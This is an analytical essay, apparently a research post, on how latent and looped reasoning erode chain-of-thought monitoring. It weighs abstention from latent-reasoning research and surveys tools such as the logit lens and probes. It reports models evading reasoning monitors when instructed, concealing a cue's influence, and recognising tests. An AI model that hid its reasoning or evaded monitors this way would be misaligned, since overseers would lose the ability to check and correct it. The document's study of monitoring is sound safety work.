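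By September the effect had reversed. During Astra's reinforcement learning, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, saw a growth in control that had not happened with earlier models. Either the training must have changed, or a more capable model must respond to it differently. Pachocki suggests one possible cause in his essay *An Alien Mind*. Reasoning models now mix thinking with using tools and talking to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to leave the private reasoning unsupervised.

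Different training might alter a change that training caused. The March result is some reason to doubt that every increase in capability must bring more control over the reasoning text.

### Better prediction and silent reasoning

The finding about pretraining is the most serious challenge to the case for abstention, because it needs no latent method at all. It rests on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next token. For a text of N tokens,

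log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e raised to this number, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's figures, measured on its internal code. If they use the natural logarithm, as is usual, they correspond to the following typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the correct token.

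| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The changes look small because they are averages over all tokens, most of which are already easy to predict. The remaining gains have to come from hard ones. For example, a line of test code might state what number a function returns for a certain input. To predict that number, the model has to work out the result in a single pass, because during pretraining it can't write out intermediate steps. Training that lowers perplexity therefore favours models that can do such calculations without writing them out. This is a plausible explanation for the link, though perplexity also improves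 when a model knows more facts.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a pseudonymous post, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. It concludes that lower perplexity reliably increases this ability and that architectural changes can increase it further. The correlation is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI's researchers also found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. But it can't show how much of the improvement lower perplexity causes, because successive models also differ in size, data and later training, which may explain some of the correlation.

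The timing fits too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If silent ability follows pretraining, people who extrapolated from the flat years would have expected too little of it from Astra, and Astra's sudden loss of monitorability would need less of a special explanation.

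However, the shape of the curve may be misleading. Thezvi notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data (text kept out of training for testing). OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the figures by itself. OpenAI adds that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, that companies can't easily compare their figures, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Pachocki still expects existing ways of auditing models to deteriorate further as perplexity falls, which is one reason he wants the industry to set limits based on it.

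### What the tests of Astra found

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It estimated Astra's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of problems by how long they take a person, at about 30 minutes, by far the highest for any GPT model. One commentator judged that Astra's general gains alone should have produced a time horizon of five to nine minutes, which would make the estimate roughly three to six times higher than those gains explain. The Institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

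In Astra's system card, OpenAI also reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly because Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less to read. Astra could evade monitors of its chain of thought when testers instructed it to. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit may not hold, because a model can write down the harmless parts of a plan and leave out only its purpose. According to Korbak, monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked reliably.

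CoT monitorability declined further with GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring "in some tests". The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

Control was already rising before Astra, the model in which looping was reported. On the test where Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 11-fold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol and about 8-fold from Sol to Astra, so by this measure the increase didn't speed up with Astra. Looping may have added something, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the growth in control.

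### Architecture, training and general ability

In September, Korbak said OpenAI's view was that Astra had become less monitorable because it was more intelligent, and he ruled out architecture changes as a cause. OpenAI's overall position was slightly weaker, since the company accepted that looping had some effect on Astra but not a major one. The November study then listed architecture among the factors that improve no-CoT reasoning. These statements are compatible if the effect is real and small, but outsiders can't tell whether it is without a measurement of its size.

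Looping could make a model's chain of thought sparser, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a sparser chain of thought is harder to interpret. Korbak and two colleagues had been raising concerns about the legibility of OpenAI's models before the company dismissed them around the start of October.

This is hard to separate from general ability because looping also improves general ability. If SMELT's estimate of the savings is right, a company with a fixed budget gets slightly better perplexity by looping. An analyst who attributes all the effects of perplexity to "intelligence" is then including some of the architecture's effect. That share is probably small, if the estimate holds at frontier scale, because successive generations of models usually differ in training compute by far more than looping saves.

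The direct contribution of extra depth is harder to estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model has a log-perplexity of 0.85, 120 layers and a no-CoT horizon of 5 minutes, while its successor has 0.76, 200 layers and 30 minutes. Lower perplexity could explain the whole sixfold increase in horizon, or extra depth could explain half of it on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2.4. Both explanations fit the two models. Data from more generations would help only if perplexity and depth sometimes changed separately, and OpenAI has published neither the layer counts nor the loop counts needed for this analysis.

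"Intelligence" also covers training choices that a company could reverse. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally applied training pressure to its models' chains of thought, and Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did until Astra caught up. Newer training data may also contain many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning, from which a model could learn that its own reasoning is monitored. Anwar and colleagues repaired some of the damage in three test models with extra training, so part of the loss seems to be reversible. Such training can make a model's written reasoning more informative, but it can't make writing necessary again for tasks the model has learned to do without it.

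The evidence so far suggests that readable reasoning would be losing value even if nobody had built a looped model. It also suggests, less strongly, that most of Astra's extra control over its reasoning comes from ordinary training and, less strongly still, that looping explains less than half of the jump in its no-CoT ability. This last judgement could easily be wrong, because it depends heavily on Pachocki's depth figure and on OpenAI's own account of its model.

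### How much abstention could still save

Even if monitoring is going to weaken anyway, the timing matters. Suppose that the hardest task a model can do silently doubles in length every D months because of ordinary progress, and that looping multiplies it once by a factor k. Looping then brings every later threshold forward by

D × log₂ k months

With a doubling time of six months and a factor of 1.5, the advance is 6 × 0.585, or about three and a half months. If looping had doubled the horizon, the advance would be six months. These inputs are again invented, but they show that abstaining from looping could at best delay the loss by some months, because the loss continues for other reasons. That delay could be valuable if researchers were close to a good substitute for CoT monitoring, but a single researcher's abstention would contribute only a small part of it.

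Coconut-style reasoning doesn't fit this formula. A text-based agent that can work silently for 30 minutes still needs written notes for a task that takes a week, and a monitor can check those notes. A frontier model that could reason in vectors for as long as it liked wouldn't need notes for a task of any length. The claim that readable reasoning is disappearing anyway is therefore a fairly good argument against avoiding work on shallow loops, but a much weaker one against withholding methods that would replace text.

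It is weaker still for short harmful acts. If an agent can do serious damage with a few minutes' thought, a monitor may already be unable to rely on Astra's text, and keeping the text readable on longer tasks won't help.

### Matched models with and without loops

A developer could settle most of the dispute by training models that differ only in the design being tested. Four versions would be enough to test looping, and one of them is just an earlier saved copy of another.

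| Version | Depth | When training stops |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary, 100 layers | 100 | At a fixed computing budget |
| B: the same layers, run twice | 200 | At the same budget as A |
| C: an earlier copy of B | 200 | When it predicts text as well as A |
| D: ordinary, 200 layers | 200 | When it predicts text as well as A |

The researchers would train all four on the same kind of data, then measure how hard a task each can do without a chain of thought. Comparing B with A gives the whole effect of choosing to loop. Comparing C with A shows the effect of the extra depth when the two models predict equally well, and comparing C with D tests Alexander's claim that looped layers are no worse for oversight than real ones.

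Suppose that A could do six-minute tasks silently, C could do 7.5-minute tasks and B could do nine-minute tasks. Looping would have increased silent ability by a factor of 1.5, which is 1.25 from depth alone multiplied by 1.2 from better prediction. OpenAI could then compare the factor of 1.5 with the jump it saw in Astra.

The team would next give A and B the same reinforcement learning and measure how well each can control its reasoning before and after. It would also need to run monitors on both, since neither proxy measures detection directly. It should train each version more than once, because small differences between single runs may be due to chance.

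Academic groups could run this comparison on models of a few billion parameters, using looping methods that are already public. The effect of looping might change with model size, so they would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes and see whether the gap between A and B grows. OpenAI may have a quicker test. If Astra still works with fewer loops than usual, the company could reduce the number of loops and measure how much of the model's silent ability disappears. A model trained for one number of loops may break at another, so a large drop would be hard to interpret, but a small one would be good evidence that looping isn't what made Astra hard to monitor.

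## Who drives latent-reasoning research and what abstention would change

If every safety researcher stopped working on latent reasoning, most of the research would continue at companies and universities. The leading papers come mainly from groups with no particular focus on safety, so losing a few ordinary papers by safety researchers would hardly slow the field. Withholding the solution to a hard problem could matter much more, because other groups might need months or years to find it.

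### The organisations behind the main papers

Three larger efforts show the direction of research since Coconut and the recurrent-depth model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented Ouro, the looped models from ByteDance and its partners, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented Loopie, a looped mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, in *Loop the Loopies!*. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) measured how much extra loops improve such models in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*.

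| Date | Work | Institutions | Main model | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Coconut, by Hao and colleagues | Meta, UC San Diego | GPT-2 | Fine-tuning of an existing model |
| February 2025 | Recurrent-depth model, by Geiping and colleagues | Institutes in Tübingen, University of Maryland, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 3.5 billion parameters | 795 billion tokens |
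| October 2025 | Ouro, by Zhu and colleagues | ByteDance and ten others, including Princeton, Mila and Peking University | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion tokens |
| July 2026 | Loopie, by Gao and colleagues | IQuest Research | 20 billion, of which 2 billion are active per token | About the same training time as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model |
| September 2026 | Scaling laws, by Chen and colleagues | Meta | 1.3 billion, of which 0.3 billion are active per token | Trillions of tokens, in order of magnitude |

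The five papers list 59 author names, 27 of them affiliated with Meta or ByteDance and none with an organisation known mainly for AI safety. Affiliations don't fully capture involvement in safety, since Geiping also studies attacks on models, and Yoshua Bengio, one of Ouro's authors, is among the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI. But if only safety organisations had abstained, all five papers would still have appeared.

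One of these projects, by Geiping and colleagues, received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a great deal of AI safety research. The researchers also thank the US Department of Energy, the defence research agency DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, a German foundation, Amazon and Capital One. The Department of Energy awarded the supercomputer time for the main run, so the project would probably have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy.

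That run used up to 4,096 graphics processors and processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. At that speed, 795 billion tokens take about 184 to 221 hours, or 750,000 to 900,000 processor-hours. Few university groups could repeat the run without a similar award.

Looped models also need more computation than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. Gao and colleagues multiply the recurrent-depth model's 3.5 billion parameters by its 32 loops and compare it to an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters. This is too high, because only about 1.5 billion of the parameters are in the part that loops. Geiping and colleagues put the computation used in training close to that of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. The same rule gives roughly 5 × 10²³ for the larger Ouro model if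 parameters are counted again each time they loop.

The size of the whole field is harder to estimate, but a hundred papers a year is a reasonable rough figure. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post written at the AI safety research group Aether, put the number of papers on recurrent language models over the previous year in double digits. At least ten papers on looping alone appeared between April and October 2026. The field also includes work on varying the number of loops from token to token (*Mixture-of-Recursions*, 2025) and on latent reasoning about images as well as text, which *The Latent Space*, a 2026 survey, covers.

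### Whether Astra owes anything to academic work

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the claim to one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". In his reply about the depth of Astra's computation, Jakub Pachocki didn't deny that the model loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's statement.

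According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That nearly confirms the report, and OpenAI later accepted that looping had some effect on how easily people can monitor Astra.

The evidence that academic papers helped is weaker. OpenAI has not confirmed The Information's claim that the technique is partly based on a published paper, and the company had many papers to draw on. Universal Transformers introduced looping to transformers in 2018, and Geiping and colleagues write that people have "(re-)discovered" the idea of recurrence in every decade. OpenAI could have learned a useful detail from a recent paper without needing that paper for the idea.

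Ouro, a model led by a large company, is a clearer case of influence because it used a published fix. After their failed runs, Geiping and colleagues got their model to train partly by returning to a "sandwich" layout, which places layers that rescale the model's numbers before and after each main operation. Eight months later, Zhu and colleagues cited the Geiping paper for the sandwich layout they used to keep Ouro's training stable.

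Even here, withholding the paper might have changed little. Geiping and colleagues point to similar layouts in a 2021 paper and in Google's Gemma models. ByteDance's team could have found the fix there, perhaps after a few failed runs. We can't tell from a published credit how long a team would have taken to find the idea elsewhere.

### Thirteen arguments about a switch to neuralese

How much a withheld idea matters also depends on whether latent methods are going to succeed at all. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects six reasons to expect companies to adopt neuralese and seven reasons to doubt it. It defines neuralese as reasoning that runs through more than 10,000 large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through something people can understand. Its writer counts five such operations per layer, so the 94-layer model Qwen3-235B performs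 470 in one pass. (This is a cruder count than opaque serial depth.)

By this definition, the looped models so far fall far short of neuralese. The recurrent-depth model's 132 layers come to 660 operations. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Pachocki's figure implies that Astra has the equivalent of at most 240, which would come to about 1,200 operations. A 100-layer model would need to loop 20 times to reach 10,000 operations.

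| Argument | Favours | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text discards most of the information in a hidden state | Neuralese | Unchanged |
| Companies spend more on training after pretraining, where recurrence costs less | Neuralese | Plausible, but Ouro gained little from reinforcement learning |
| Many researchers are working on recurrent models | Neuralese | Stronger |
| Some people seem to think without words | Neuralese | Unchanged and weak |
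| Training may find good reasoning methods more easily in weights than in written tokens | Neuralese | Unchanged and speculative |
| In principle, hidden reasoning can do everything written reasoning can, and more | Neuralese | True in principle, but the gains from looping level off |
| Training data makes natural language a good medium for models to think in | Text | Still strong against replacing text |
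| Recurrence makes training harder to run in parallel | Text | Applies to Coconut, much less to looping |
| Readable reasoning helps companies and customers find faults | Text | Still strong |
| Most people rely heavily on words when thinking | Text | Unchanged and weak |
| No neuralese model works at scale | Text | Still true of neuralese, out of date for looping |
| Deeper models take longer to train and run | Text | Still strong |
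| Readable reasoning makes models safer | Text | Weaker as a restraint since Astra |

Looping has spread faster than Coconut because it allows more parallel training. An ordinary transformer can train on every token of a text at once, but Coconut has to compute its latent thoughts one after another, even in training, which Hao and colleagues name as an obstacle to efficient training. A looped model can still update all the tokens together on each loop. This makes it slower than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters, but it avoids the much longer delay of computing thoughts one at a time.

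Training after pretraining has helped recurrence less than the post suggested it might. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro in two ways, and neither clearly improved the model. The first let Ouro stop looping early on easy tokens, but their fast text-generation software was built for models in which every token takes the same path. The second fixed the number of loops at four. Training then ran normally but brought no gain, perhaps because the small models had little room left to improve. Someone will probably solve the software problem, since it is ordinary engineering.

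The claim that nothing works at scale is now the most out of date, at least for looping. For years, researchers usually found that a developer with several times the computation got better results by adding parameters than by adding loops. Gao and colleagues say that Loopie beats an ordinary model that takes the same time to train. They took a 48-layer design, halved the stored layers to 24 and ran each layer twice. That freed enough memory to train more efficiently, and they used the time saved to train a larger model with 27 wider layers.

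Loopie's advantage depends on how one counts cost. It does about 42% more theoretical computation than the model it beat:

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

where the last number on each side of the division is the width of the layers. The two models match only in measured training time, which a different set of machines might change. A company cares about real training time, so this is a fair test of whether looping pays on that hardware, but it doesn't show that looping uses computation better in general. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes controlled comparisons of looping in ordinary pretraining as mixed. It also cites work in which looped models did about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning tasks and much worse on memorisation.

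Loopie also shows that looping need not make a model much deeper. Its data pass through 54 layers, an eighth more than the ordinary model's 48. A developer who uses loops mainly to save memory may therefore weaken oversight very little.

More loops bring smaller and smaller gains. Chen and colleagues describe this with an "effective" number of parameters, the size that an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well:

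N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

Here N is the model's actual number of parameters, N_loop is the number in the looped part, and R is the number of loops. The constant κ₁ sets the largest possible gain, and κ₂ sets how many loops it takes to approach it. If κ₂ were 2, two loops would give 39% of the possible gain, three 63% and nine 98%.

They fitted this formula on models with up to eight loops and used it to predict results with up to sixteen. Its typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula in which the gain slows but never stops, and 0.257 for one in which every loop helps equally. In mixture-of-experts models, where a token can use different parameters on each loop, the gains last longer. The limit is still an extrapolation, because a formula fitted on a few loops may not hold for hundreds.

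Running a model for more loops also multiplies the wait for each token and, with a standard cache, the memory that the cache needs (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues first trained Ouro with eight loops, ran into instability and cut the number to four. According to *Truncate or Not?* (2026), looped mixture-of-experts models commonly use two. With present methods, companies have good reason to stop at a few loops even if they don't care about safety.

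In the comments on *13 Arguments*, one reader added that text could also help a model improve, because a developer can insert a correction into a written chain of thought, let the model continue and train on the result if the answer gets better. Doing the same with vectors would be much harder. Another reader argued that a model that keeps learning while it works could carry thoughts forward in its changing weights, with or without latent reasoning. The post's writer replied that such a model would still have to write out any reasoning too long for one pass. That reply seems right about a single chain of reasoning, but weaker for a plan the model builds up over many weight updates.

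When the post appeared, a prediction market gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would mainly reason in text, and the post's writer thought the chance was slightly higher. Evidence since then suggests that shallow looping is likely to stay. It gives much less support to the idea that vectors will soon replace written reasoning, because nobody has overcome the problems of training models to reason in vectors at scale.

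### Two illustrations of how much delay abstention buys

Suppose that a field produces 100 equally useful papers a year and that safety researchers withhold three of them. Suppose also that other groups would have produced 80% of that work anyway. The field then loses

3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6 papers

which is 0.6% of a year's output, or about two days of progress. If the duplicates take some months to appear, the field is further behind in the meantime, but never by more than the value of all three papers, which is 11 days.

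Now suppose that safety researchers withhold one idea that has a 10% chance of being the missing piece, without which latent reasoning won't work at scale. Another group would find it six months later. The expected delay is

0.10 × 182 days ≈ 18 days

Both examples are illustrations with assumed numbers. The second result is an average over a 90% chance that withholding the idea delays nothing and a 10% chance that it delays the method by half a year.

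The rare important idea accounts for most of the expected delay because a field can do without most of its papers but may have to wait for a solution to its main obstacle. In the second example, the chance of being the missing piece would have to fall to about 1.2% for the expected delay to match the first. Much of an ordinary paper's expected effect may also come from the chance that it is the missing piece. If each of the three withheld papers had a 1% chance, that alone would add about five and a half days to the expected delay.

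The time until someone else finds the idea matters as much as the chance that it is important. The expected delay, in days, is:

| Chance of being the missing piece | Found a month later | Found six months later | Found two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 3 | 18 | 73 |
| 50% | 15 | 91 | 365 |

The real delay could be smaller if a company already has the idea and is keeping it private, as OpenAI did with Astra's architecture until the leak. A 50% chance of this would cut that company's expected delay from 18 days to nine. The delay could also be smaller if something else is holding up the method. If the necessary software would take eight months to build, withholding an idea that others would find within six would not delay the field. Withholding the idea also delays anyone who needs it to build monitors.

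Researchers can also easily overestimate their own ideas. If a field of 100 papers a year finds one missing piece every two years, a typical paper has a 0.5% chance of containing it, and withholding the paper because of that chance gives an expected delay of less than a day. A researcher would need specific evidence to justify a figure like 10%, such as a method that kept improving over dozens of loops at a reasonable cost, or a way to train Coconut-style reasoners in parallel without written solutions. A small improvement to a two-loop model would not justify that figure, and a safety researcher who publishes one probably speeds up the field by hours or days.

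Academic researchers may also have trouble knowing which ideas matter. Gao and colleagues compared running each layer twice in a row with running the whole stack twice. Repeating the whole stack did slightly better at first, but repeating each layer overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. The recurrent-depth model was trained on fewer tokens than that, so a group working at its scale could have withheld whole-stack repetition because it looked more useful, and published the layer-by-layer design as a failure.

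### How quickly other groups find the same idea

There are some signs that other groups quickly duplicate work on looping. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the recurrent-depth model, also found that looping improves reasoning and linked the loops to hidden chains of thought. *Loop-μP* (2026), on scaling looped models reliably, names two concurrent papers that stabilise them by adjusting how strongly each layer's output counts. Chen and colleagues list four other attempts to describe how looped models scale, all published between April and September 2026.

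These examples mostly concern problems that many people were already working on, but they are only partly duplicates. For instance, two of the four earlier scaling studies fixed the number of loops at two, so neither could have produced Chen and colleagues' formula for the effect of more loops. Without their paper, the field would have known a good deal about the subject but not that result.

Harder problems can stay open for a long time. *13 Arguments* notes that researchers have known for about 30 years that recurrence and depth can make training unstable. About eight years passed between Universal Transformers and the report that a leading company was using loops in its flagship model. Some of that delay came from waiting for better hardware and for companies to become interested, so it doesn't measure how long it took to find a missing idea. Still, it suggests that six months could be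 far too short for the most valuable ideas.

The dates of independent discoveries would be better evidence. For each important method, a historian of the field could look for a second group that reached the same result without having seen the first group's work. Dated code, conference submissions and internal experiment logs would be more reliable than publication dates, because a group that finishes second often changes its project or never publishes.

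The historian would also have to include ideas that nobody has found again. Imagine 20 withheld ideas, of which other groups found 12 after two months and four after ten months, while four were still unknown to others after three years. The typical wait would be two months, but the average would be at least

(12 × 2 + 4 × 10 + 4 × 36) / 20 = 10.4 months

A study that left out the last four ideas would put the average at four months and make abstention look much less effective than it was. It would be best to calculate separate averages for routine improvements and for solutions to long-standing problems, because the case for withholding an idea depends mainly on how long such solutions take to reappear.

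Companies hold some of the most useful records. If OpenAI disclosed when it first trained a looped model and which papers its engineers had read by then, outsiders could see whether academic work came before its decision or happened at the same time. Results that a company kept secret and others later published would be even more informative, because they would show how long others took to reach the same result. Once a result is published, that is usually impossible to learn.

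## What building latent reasoners has taught about monitoring them

Withholding a latent-reasoning method can delay the development of monitors as well as models. How much that matters depends on what researchers learn from the latent reasoners they already have. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that people working on AI safety need to understand the "language" of latent vectors to judge the situation. Several groups have tried to read it and have decoded a good deal from small models, mostly on school arithmetic. Nearly all of them used public latent-reasoning methods and tools developed for ordinary models.

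### Reading a latent thought as a word

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to a vector from somewhere inside the model. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses it on CODI to see when the model settles on each intermediate value. The lens works as follows:

1. Take the vector h that the model computed at some layer and position.
2. Rescale it with the normalisation that the model applies before it writes a token.
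3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix W, which normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and look at the highest-ranked tokens.

In symbols,

p = softmax(W × norm(h) + b)

where b is a fixed offset and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens suits Coconut particularly well. Coconut's latent thoughts are last hidden states, the same vectors from which a model normally picks a word, so the lens shows what the model would have written at that point. In an ordinary model, the lens has to treat an early vector as though it were a final one.

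*CODI* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that the decoded vectors contained valid intermediate results over 75% of the time on problems of up to three steps. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter CODI model stored the two intermediate results of three-step problems in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors.

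They also used linear probes. To make one, researchers collect vectors from many problems, label each with a property of interest and fit one weight to every number in the vector. The probe then estimates the probability of that property as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe that works shows that the vector contains the information, but the model may not use it. To test that, researchers can replace the vector with one from a different problem and see whether the answer changes to match, a technique called activation patching. Cywinski and colleagues found that these standard tools were enough for their model, but it was small and could only do mathematics.

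### Recovering whole solutions

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for complete solutions instead of single values. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). For each GSM8K problem, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens from every latent vector and searched backwards from the answer for a known solution. A step counted only if the numbers it used appeared before its result.

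One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-ranked tokens in Coconut's vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, as a written solution would. Among correctly answered problems, the search found a valid solution this often:

| Model | Numbers from the vectors only | Numbers from the question also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
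| The other three models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions from unrelated problems of the same length, they found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time, so the search was not simply finding any solution they tried.

A real monitor wouldn't have a correct solution to search for, so they also tried guessing which calculation had produced each decoded number, then changing the question to check the guess. If a vector seems to hold 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 10 in the question to 12 should change the decoded number to 36. They made three such changes for each step. In 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, they found a full solution in which every step passed at least one check. In 67%, every step passed all three.

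The method worked much less well on wrong answers, with a success rate up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a failure to find a solution could warn users of a likely mistake. But a monitor for harmful intent has to work when the model is competently doing something harmful, and these experiments don't test that. The method also relies on knowing that the hidden steps are sums of whole numbers, and nobody has an equally simple way to check a guess about a plan.

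*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* compared latent vectors with written reasoning more directly. It averaged neighbouring latent vectors that seemed to match one written step, then compared the average with the hidden states of an equivalent model that wrote the step out. The two were very similar, and the paper concludes that latent vectors are "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from similarity, because models trained on the same problems might have similar vectors for other reasons. A convincing comparison needs a control model with the same training but no latent thoughts.

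### Several search paths in one vector

All of these decoding methods assume that a latent vector holds one step of reasoning, but theoretical work suggests that it could hold many. *BDH-CQ* (2026), a paper on another recurrent design, summarises a 2025 result that continuous thoughts can represent several frontiers of a search at once and extend them in parallel. Suppose a puzzle is a network in which every point leads to three new ones. After three steps, a written chain has followed one path, while a latent vector could in principle hold a blend of all 27 points that are three steps away. A monitor that decoded only the top-ranked word would miss the other 26.

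The models that researchers have studied don't seem to reason this way when they solve logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the latent reasoning early and made the models answer. On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues' puzzle set, and on a similar set called PrOntoQA, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. Models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98% of their steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that some search might happen while the model processes the question, but the latent thoughts can't be essential to it.

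They also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, latent thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with answering immediately. Even on GSM8K, they clearly helped only one of the four models, by 5.9 points. For the others, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.9 to a loss of 2.4. Hao and colleagues had found a much larger benefit on GSM8K with a different comparison, so this doesn't settle how useful Coconut's vectors are. But it means researchers have practised reading models whose latent reasoning may contribute little to their answers, and have had no good example of parallel search to practise on.

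### Reading a looped model after each loop

The logit lens gave much less clear results for Huginn, Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer at once. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen in the ranking of decoded tokens before the final answer did. In the 67 suitable problems that it got right, both rose together in the first few loops, and in most of these problems they swapped places around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues thought this might mean that the model was revising its answer, but they didn't investigate further.

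How readable Huginn's vectors were depended heavily on the layer and the decoding tool. One tool was the logit lens, and the other was a "coda lens", which passes a vector through Huginn's last two layers before decoding it. In one example from the fourth of the looped layers, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same vector. At the first looped layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "clarification". A monitor that used the wrong lens could mistake a readable vector for gibberish.

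Huginn was also a poor model in which to look for hidden reasoning. It solved only 19% of these sums. On GSM8K, it stayed below 5% without written steps, even with 256 loops, but scored about 25% in the same study when it could write its steps out. Lu and colleagues say their tools may have missed a subtler kind of reasoning, but Huginn may have been doing little hidden reasoning.

Looped models are easier to read in one respect. Each loop ends at the same place in the network, so the model's output layers can decode a word from there without the approximation that an ordinary model requires. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) used this to examine eight models of 1 to 3.5 billion parameters after every loop. In six of them, 76 to 89% of the tokens in an answer had reached their final form after the first loop. In Huginn, only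 33% had, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops to reach 90%.

So for most tokens, most of these models do little that a monitor would miss. But in a 1,000-token answer from one of the six faster models, the predictions for between 110 and 240 tokens would change after the first loop, and those might include the tokens the model's decision depends on. Predictions didn't change noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems, so the number of changes doesn't show how much hard thinking the loops do.

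Two more papers suggest that some information in looped models is fairly easy to find. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studied very small looped models and found that stored facts became readable earlier than in unlooped models of equal total depth. When the researchers altered the part of a vector that represented an intermediate entity, the later entities and the final answer also changed, which is good evidence that the model used the information they had read.

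*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes to rank finished answers by quality. Probes trained on the second or third loop worked on the fourth with no measurable loss in performance, so a monitor may not need a new probe for each loop. However, on a related test of whether answers were correct, a language model that read only the visible text did about as well as the probe across questions. Probes are therefore most useful for information that the text doesn't contain.

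Looped models also let researchers check how extra loops affect the written reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran ByteDance's Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. They put a cue in the prompt, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and asked a monitor to tell from the chain of thought whether the model had relied on it. The 1.4-billion-parameter model became harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks when they told it to conceal the cue's influence:

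| Task | Monitorability with 4 loops | Monitorability with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

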